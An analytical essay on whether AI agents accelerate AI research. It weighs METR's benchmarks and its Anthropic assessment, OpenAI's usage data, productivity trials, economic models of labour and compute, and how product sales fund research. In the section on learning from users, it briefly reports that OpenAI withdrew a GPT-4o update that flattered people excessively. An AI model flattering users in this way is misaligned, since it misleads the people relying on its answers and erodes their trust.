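At a 50% success rate, the ceiling on METR's measurements limits the comparison with benchmarks. If OpenAI's October models are at least as good as the best model METR has measured, their benchmark horizon is at least 16 hours, more than seven times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, but nobody knows how much longer it is. So there is a gap at both success rates, but only the 80% results support the claim that it is widening.

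Which success rate matters depends on the work. A researcher who can spot a failed experiment quickly may find 50% good enough. Someone who lets an agent change code that customers rely on needs much more than 80%.

### Bad requests, wrong clocks and changing habits

Some failures at a laboratory aren't the agent's fault. A researcher may forget to mention a file, or ask for something that can't be done. If a tenth of OpenAI's requests were impossible for such reasons, October's success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% length in the rough calculation would rise from 16 to 26 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. These are big changes, but both results are still far short of nine hours. How far to correct for this is also debatable, because working out what a vague request means is part of most jobs.

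Errors in the estimated human times also make the 80% length look shorter. Nobody timed people doing OpenAI's tasks, whereas METR's timings come mostly from people doing the work. When one-hour and ten-hour jobs are both wrongly placed in the two-to-four-hour band, success rates become more alike across the bands and the curve flattens. If the true curve were as steep in October as the March figures imply, the same 50% length of 2 hours 13 minutes would give an 80% length of 33 minutes instead of 16.

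A more serious problem is that the two sides of the comparison may be timing people with different levels of expertise. METR times skilled newcomers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's 16 minutes is the time needed by a researcher who knows the code, the same job might take one of METR's testers 160 minutes. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 3.3-fold, and Google's to about 4.1-fold. At the usual doubling rates, real work would be 7 to 12 months behind the benchmark.

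Ten is the top of the range, though, and it isn't clear whose time OpenAI's estimates represent. The September report describes them only as the time a human would take. If they represent a competent newcomer's time, the two sets of times are already comparable and need no correction. OpenAI could clear this up by having its researchers time themselves on a few hundred of the tasks.

People also change what they delegate as agents improve. OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the rise since March. Its September report found especially notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two types of work with the highest success rates. Suppose agents complete 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of inference-code jobs. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the requests to half, average success rises from 30% to 52% even if the agents don't improve.

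Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more people are giving long jobs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among individual users outside OpenAI, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's bands group jobs by length, so the jobs within a band can still get harder. If researchers now delegate three-hour jobs they once thought too delicate, the success rate could stay flat even though the AI has improved.

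The 33-fold figure is therefore probably too high, mainly because of the clocks. But none of these corrections is likely to close the gap completely, and Naam's central point holds up. A nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean that a laboratory can hand nine-hour jobs to AI.

### What happened when people used the tools

Session records also can't show whether people get more done with an agent than without one. METR tested this in early 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

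The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased their working time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers knew their own code better than the AI did, the projects had high standards for tests and documentation, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

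The trial shows that AI tools can score well on benchmarks without helping experts on familiar work. It also shows that people can be wrong about whether the tools speed them up or slow them down, so productivity surveys need an independent check. It isn't evidence about the agents of late 2026, since both the models and the way people use them have changed.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. By then the design had begun to fail, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it.

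AI would probably have helped most with these missing tasks, so the results probably understate its benefit. METR thought AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered the new data too weak to say by how much and decided to redesign the experiment. The developers' reluctance is some evidence that they valued the tools, though the first trial is a reason to be careful about treating it as proof.

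### Two research questions, two rejected papers

In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on something closer to a research job, as described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

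The agents managed the engineering, but the authors unambiguously rejected both papers. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that.

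More time or money wouldn't obviously have helped. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent, although the agents could see what remained and had been encouraged to use it. AI reviewers also found many of the faults that the human experts found later, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of running better experiments.

This is good evidence that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it, which agrees with the weaknesses in judgement and planning that OpenAI's own staff report. But the evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges both limits. It would also help to know how capable human outsiders would have done with the same question and the same six days, since some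 of their papers would surely have been rejected too.

### A measurement that would settle it

Nobody has tested people and agents on the same sample of real work. A laboratory could do this by drawing several hundred tasks at random from its researchers' plans, before anyone decides which ones suit an agent. An outside group would define success for each task. Colleagues who know the code and skilled newcomers would each do the task separately and be timed, while agents worked from the same instructions. Reviewers would judge all the results without knowing who had produced them.

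Comparing the two sets of human times would show how much of Naam's gap comes from how the tasks were timed. Human success rates are also needed, because nobody knows how often a colleague would complete OpenAI's two-to-four-hour requests without asking a question. If colleagues completed only 70%, it would be odd to hold agents to 80%. With 200 tasks in a band, a measured success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, which is precise enough for this purpose.

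To see whether the gap is growing, the laboratory would keep some tasks secret and give those same tasks to each new model, so that changes in delegation couldn't affect the trend. Longer projects would need fewer tasks and more patient reviewers, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

If agents succeeded 80% of the time on jobs that take newcomers several hours, Naam's gap would mostly be an artefact of how the jobs are timed, and forecasters could keep using benchmark trends with a modest delay added. If agents reached that success rate only on jobs that take newcomers half an hour, and that length barely increased with each new model while benchmark scores kept climbing, forecasts based on those scores would lose most of their credibility.

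## Do AI tools speed up the research that would lead to AGI?

OpenAI's researchers give their agents more work every month, although the agents still fail at most of the longer jobs. OpenAI reported in its November update that the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. According to Infobae, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

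These figures measure how much work the agents do, not how fast AI is improving. Some of that work is wasted, and some speeds up tasks that weren't delaying research. The labour uplift, or how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it, is therefore smaller than these figures. The research acceleration, or how many times faster AI capabilities improve, is usually smaller still, because research also needs computing power.

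### Why 12 times the labour gives much less than 12 times the progress

Suppose AI makes four fifths of a researcher's work 20 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. A project that took her 100 hours now takes 24, with 4 hours for the work AI speeds up and 20 for the rest, so her labour uplift is about 4.2. Even if AI did its share instantly, her uplift would be only 5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this limit at OpenAI, where tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they fill more of each researcher's day.

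She then has to test her ideas, using chips she shares with her colleagues. A simple way to include the chips is a formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

research speed = L^0.4 × C^0.6

L is the amount of research labour and C is the amount of computing power, each as a multiple of its earlier level. The exponents 0.4 and 0.6 are only illustrative. With 12 times the labour and the same computing power, research goes 12^0.4 ≈ 2.7 times as fast.

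Cobb–Douglas assumes that labour can replace chips moderately well. Researchers with more time could, for example, plan each experiment more carefully or find a way to run it on a smaller model. Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution, and in Cobb–Douglas it is 1. If labour is a poor substitute for chips, with an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes:

research speed = 1 / (0.4/L + 0.6/C)

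| Labour, with the same chips | Research speed, moderate substitution | Research speed, poor substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 times | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.67 |

With poor substitution, even an infinite number of researchers can't raise the speed above 1/0.6, or 1.67 times, because they would all be waiting for experiments to finish. The two columns differ greatly for large uplifts but look similar for small ones, so we can't tell from early experience with AI tools which is closer to the truth.

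Cotra uses the moderate version, which gives labour and computing power equal weight, to estimate the labour uplift if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use it more efficiently. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, that search must go more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if better methods normally account for half to two thirds of progress. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. With equal weights, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so she squares these figures to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

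That range applies to the start of the acceleration. AI then has to provide increasing uplift to maintain the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the human staff is still growing at its old rate. This is how Cotra arrives at an uplift of roughly tenfold. She compares it to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve less, since they would have to coordinate with one another.

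### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is the best outside evidence on how much faster progress has become. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

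The access was unusually broad. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- training compute, headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances;
- internal surveys, amounts of code, and spending on agents;
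- about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR believed the two employees it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed people on this subject. Working with them helped METR understand the data, but it also meant that much of the explanation came from inside the company.

METR's headline estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's illustration that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR's wider judgement about well-specified tasks, which draws on all its evidence, compares the present pace with the 19 months from March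 2024 to October 2025. Cotra's summary gives this period as a single year.

News reports and blogs give several different ranges for this estimate, and some mix them up. METR's range of 1.3 to 3, for instance, is its judgement about which values would not surprise it, but Zvi labels it a confidence interval.

| Speed-up | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
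| 1.5–2.8 | 95% confidence interval for that figure |
| 1.1–2.9 | Estimates from other reasonable ways to analyse the scores |
| 1.4 | The estimate when METR includes models from all developers |
| About 2, but possibly 1.3 or 3 | METR's overall judgement about well-specified tasks |

The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the scores around the trend but not for the choice of analysis, and some other analyses show almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement is the best range to cite because it also reflects evidence that isn't public. NDTV reports some disagreement within the team, although METR as an organisation concluded that the pace had doubled.

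The estimate also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR counted three that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newer models make METR's figure higher. Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hasn't changed since.

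Anthropic's earlier figures fit that reading. Its trend through Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above. Because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos, its score is weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving. The unreleased models are better evidence, but outsiders can't test them.

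### How METR ruled out computing power, and why it credits AI

METR had Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that the company didn't begin to increase its training compute much faster than before. Such a change would have made its models improve faster without any help from AI. Training compute may have grown a great deal, but its growth didn't speed up, so it can't explain why progress did.

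METR is much less sure what did cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but this estimate is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this will change soon. According to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

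METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from a report of about 100 pages. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

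The redactions are a reason to treat the assessment with caution, but not to ignore it. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Their conclusion is more persuasive because the data changed their minds. But the result would be much stronger if a second group reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

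### How productive Anthropic's staff really are

The 12-fold uplift comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a productivity gain for one employee doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

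Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold uplift. Redwood suggests interpreting such a claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the tools were worth that much. By the same test, a 12-fold uplift means that an employee would need 12 working days without AI to match one day with it.

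People's answers also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but the extra nine may be worth very little. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

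Code output is harder to exaggerate than answers to a poll. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. For instance, if coding has a weight of 0.4 in research work, eight times the code gives an uplift of 8^0.4, or 2.3. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, including that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is fourfold and the uplift falls to 1.7.

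Anthropic also has an automation index, which rates how much of its AI research Claude does. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, though, and a task that Claude leads may not matter much. The last few per cent could also take longest to automate, since they probably include choosing what to work on.

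Together, these measures suggest that an uplift of at least 2 is likely and that a much higher one is possible, but none gives good independent support for an uplift of 12. This weakens the case for citing Cotra's estimate and the Slack polls as confirmation of each other. Cotra's tenfold figure follows from METR's doubling only if AI caused most of that doubling, and METR's reasons for thinking it did are redacted.

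### Other explanations for the speed-up

The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledges, and that would exaggerate the speed-up. Suppose Anthropic's normal pace is 17 points a year, but it was only 13 in the comparison period and 25 in the past year. The past year's pace would then be 1.9 times that of the comparison period, but less than 1.5 times the normal pace.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, even if new ideas arrive no faster than before. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, though METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models are now among the best in the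 world, so if they keep improving at the new rate through 2027, catching up will no longer explain the pace.

Rising spending is harder to rule out as a cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, staff, data and training exercises. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so it could afford to. If twice as much money produces twice as much progress, AI tools need not have made research any more efficient. METR saw data on several of these inputs and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the figures are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much of it spending might explain.

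The index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. Progress on messier work may have accelerated less, or not at all. Naam largely left Anthropic out of his comparison of benchmarks with real use because the company hadn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI's records add

OpenAI's own measurements point to a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index, compared with 14 points a year for the field since late 2024 on Epoch's own index. OpenAI's rate is 17% faster, well short of a doubling. Even this difference may not be real, because the two indices aren't identical and the periods overlap.

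Scores published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, show a sharper change. They measure how well OpenAI's models predict text and code they haven't seen, and lower is better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that began producing important mathematical results scored about 0.76. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the scores hardly moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

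OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Its progress therefore sped up on at least one measure without AI being the main cause, which weakens the inference that AI is driving progress whenever progress gets faster. This doesn't refute METR, which studied a different company. OpenAI's measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining and relies on a small sample of unseen text, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact.

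OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with AI helping to carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

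These are a few people's recollections, and it can be hard to tell who had an idea first in a long conversation. But they match what Anthropic's staff told METR, and they show where AI's contribution is beginning to change. An assistant that only implements ideas speeds up research until people run out of ideas worth trying. If it can also suggest the missing modification, it may remove that limit. An OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

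In another survey, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In the Cobb–Douglas example, a team that loses 30% of its computing power keeps 0.7^0.6, or 81%, of its research speed, and one that loses 40% of its people keeps 0.6^0.4, or 82%. If the agents would just offset either loss, they make research roughly 1.2 times as fast, which corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.7.

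The researchers' two answers fit the moderate formula better, at least with these weights, because they agree closely under it. Under poor substitution, the answer about headcount would still imply an uplift of 1.7, but the answer about computing power would imply 2.8. This is weak evidence, because the trade was hypothetical and people may not want to imagine losing their colleagues. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, which suggests a larger gain. Even so, an uplift of 12 at one company is hard to reconcile with willingness to give up only 40% of the staff at another. Someone who believed AI made the team 12 times as productive should be willing to give up more than 90% of it.

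### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra describes two conditions for meeting it under the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

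A doubling by METR's measure could fall short of the threshold in Anthropic's policy, because METR's comparison period may have been slow, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* earlier rate. The policy is less demanding in other respects, since Anthropic only has to expect the doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly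 two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The criticism is fair. Nobody can measure this quantity precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so saying that the threshold hasn't been crossed implies false certainty. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

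METR had also objected to Anthropic's February report, concluding in May that it didn't adequately support its case (METR, 2026). METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it, which is roughly what METR now thinks has happened.

By early November, Anthropic was warning investors in its S-1, the filing for its share sale, that it might soon meet the threshold. ETV Bharat reported that McCandlish also promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside the company and where it stands against its policy. The baseline rate Anthropic uses is the most useful thing that report could include, since the same recent scores can pass or fail depending on the baseline.

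### When the feedback sustains itself

Doubling the pace of research doesn't mean that progress will keep getting faster. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one may take more work to find. Progress keeps getting faster only if each gain raises research speed by more than it raises the difficulty of further gains.

Suppose the first doubling of AI's software efficiency takes 12 months with a fixed supply of chips. The time for each later doubling is

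next doubling = last doubling × (increase in work needed ÷ increase in research speed)

| Each doubling makes research faster by a factor of | Each doubling makes the next one harder by a factor of | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 12, 10, 8.3, 6.9 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 |

In the top row, the intervals shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds 72 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely good software after six years. People call this a software-only singularity, though some limit would stop it first. In the bottom row, AI helps as much as in the middle row, but progress slows because the remaining ideas are too hard to find.

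The early date for superintelligence in Tom Davidson's toy model holds only if the real world resembles the top row. The model can't show that it does, because its result depends on the values someone chooses for two factors.

The top row is hard to maintain if labour and chips are poor substitutes for each other. If fixed computing power caps research speed at 1.67 times its starting level, each new doubling must eventually add less speed than the one before, while ideas keep getting harder to find. The loop then fades even if AI can replace every researcher. People who expect a singularity can answer that better software also lets experiments use less computing power. A method that halves the computing power needed for training lets researchers run twice as many tests on the same chips, so the effective supply isn't fixed. But this helps less if ideas have to be tested at the full scale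 of the latest models, which keeps growing.

METR's assessment offers some evidence on this dispute. With the illustrative weights and poor substitution between labour and chips, extra labour alone could never have doubled the pace. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, then labour substitutes for chips better than that, labour has a larger weight, or AI is also getting more out of the chips. Any of these would strengthen the feedback. The assessment is much weaker evidence of how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find, which can take years to show up in the data.

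Pachocki expects that many easy ideas remain to be found, since simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession, as soon as 2027. A large stock of overlooked ideas would keep research easy for a while and allow a burst of progress, but the burst wouldn't last indefinitely, because AI would use up the ideas faster than people did.

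The clearest sign that the loop sustains itself would be progress that keeps speeding up while chips and staff grow at the same rate. The Slack polls allow a rough prediction. If labour uplift really doubled in a few months, from 6 to 12, research in the Cobb–Douglas example should now be 2^0.4, or about 1.3, times as fast as before the doubling. Anthropic's scores should then soon rise noticeably faster than the 1.9-fold rate METR measured over the whole year. If they keep rising at the same rate, the uplift may still be growing, but only fast enough to offset the problems getting harder.

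A company whose loop has stalled can still speed up research by buying chips. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, 12 times the labour raises research speed to only 1.6 times its original level. Doubling computing power as well raises it to 3 times the original level.

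## Does selling today's tools fund AGI or divert effort from it?

AI companies pay for their chips with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers, so chatbots and coding agents appear to be funding work on AGI. But François Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years, probably five to ten. He said it had caused the leading companies to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about language models had crowded out other AI research.

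### Where a dollar of sales goes

OpenAI's revenue was $13.07bn in 2025, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and TechSpot summarised. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) adds that the accounts are audited and that people familiar with the figures confirmed them to the Financial Times. OpenAI spent $19.18bn on research and development, $7.5bn on serving its users, and $5.73bn on sales and marketing.

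The table compares this with two half-years of figures from Anthropic's S-1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the parts Anthropic did not disclose.

| For each dollar of sales | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 57 cents | 88 cents | 15 cents |
| Marketing and partners' fees | 44 cents | 10 cents | 19 cents |
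| Left for everything else | −1 cent | 2 cents | 66 cents |
| Spent on research | $1.47, including salaries | At least $1.03, computing only | At least 36 cents, computing only |

OpenAI's sales in 2025 paid for no research at all once it had covered the cost of serving and finding customers. Investors paid for the research. Anthropic was in the same position in early 2025, but a year later its sales covered all its research computing and left about 30 cents per dollar for salaries and other costs. (These came to slightly more than 30 cents, so it still made a small operating loss.)

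Anthropic's margin may not last. Its serving costs had stayed down because it couldn't meet all the demand it had. In the third quarter it rented $5bn of extra computing power at short notice, which costs much more than booking years ahead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its sales per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to about $1.71.

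Serving customers also takes chips away from research. In the first half of 2026, paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget, and free users used at most another 7%. If Anthropic had kept the same chips but served nobody, its researchers would have had about 1.5 times as much computing power. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula with the illustrative exponent of 0.6, research would have been 1.3 times as fast.

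But without customers, Anthropic could not have afforded all those chips. Its spending on research computing rose almost fivefold in a year, which by the same formula makes research 2.6 times as fast. This is a rough comparison, because investors paid for part of the increase and a dollar doesn't always buy the same amount of computing. Still, the growth in research computing that sales helped pay for seems to have affected the speed of research much more than the loss of chips to customers.

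OpenAI's split in 2024 was similar. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5bn on computing for research and development and $1.8bn, or 26% of the total, on inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. OpenAI had also spread some of its research costs over several years, and Epoch had to guess how many.

Research budgets pay for much more than the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. No company reveals how much of this work is meant to improve the next product and how much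 explores ideas that may take ten years to produce results. The most important diversion of effort could therefore be hidden within research budgets.

Companies may also use a smaller share of their computing power to serve customers as AI becomes more useful for research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the leading company would use 35% of its computing power for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5–10% for running AI researchers. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Paying customers' share of its computing budget fell from at most 44% to at most 27% in a year, even though revenue grew 14-fold.

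### What investors pay for

Sales of AI tools attract more money from investors than they bring in directly. In November 2026 Anthropic and its shareholders sold $107.3bn of shares in its flotation and a private placement, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Its sales were running at $81bn a year, so investors paid about $18.50 per dollar of annual sales. OpenAI had raised $122bn in March, when it was losing far more.

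Some investors will also fund a company that has nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence without releasing other products first, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3bn. That is less than 3% of what Anthropic's November share sale raised. The difference suggests that investors will fund AGI research on Anthropic's scale only if they can see customers, though Anthropic also had far more technical progress to show them.

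Investors who buy shares because of Claude's sales are also paying for attempts to automate AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. OpenAI is even more committed to spending on research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI expected in an earlier forecast to spend nearly $440bn on training by the end of the decade.

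Today's tools probably bring AGI closer mainly by attracting investment, provided the companies are working on the right approach. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50bn on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. No government or charity seems likely to fund such an increase in a single year.

### What companies learn from users

Customers also show developers what to fix. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT using requests that customers had sent to GPT-3. People wrote good answers to some of the requests and ranked the model's answers to others. Judges preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

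The code editor Cursor learns faster from its users. Its model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In 2025 Cursor was using these choices to retrain the model several times a day. It reported that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Both companies made their models more useful, but it's less clear that they brought AGI closer. Developers can learn a lot from users' choices about what people want from a tool, but little about how to give a network continual learning. Those choices can also mislead developers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. Many business customers don't let AI companies train on their data.

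Records of long jobs are probably more valuable than ratings, because they show where an agent went wrong and how a person corrected it. But AI companies get plenty of such records from their own staff. Customer data therefore probably helps much less than sales revenue does, unless someone works out how a model can retain what it learns from its work for customers. If that happens, the company with the most customers would have the most experience to learn from.

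### Can five to ten years be right?

Chollet made his claim 19 months after ChatGPT came out. Even if research on the right approach had stopped completely on the day of its launch, the delay by June 2024 would have been 19 months. He must therefore have been counting delay that was still to come, or dating the damage from earlier. In general,

delay = years of diversion × (1 − speed of the right research as a share of its normal speed)

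A diversion that halves the speed of the right research must last ten years to cause a five-year delay, and one that reduces the speed by a fifth must last 25 years. Chollet's estimate requires a very severe or very long diversion, and he offered no calculation to support it.

He did compare today with 2015 and 2016, when he says a thousandth as many people worked on AI but progress was faster because they explored more directions. This is hard to check because nobody agrees on how to measure progress across such different periods. Early progress can also be fast simply because the easy ideas are still available.

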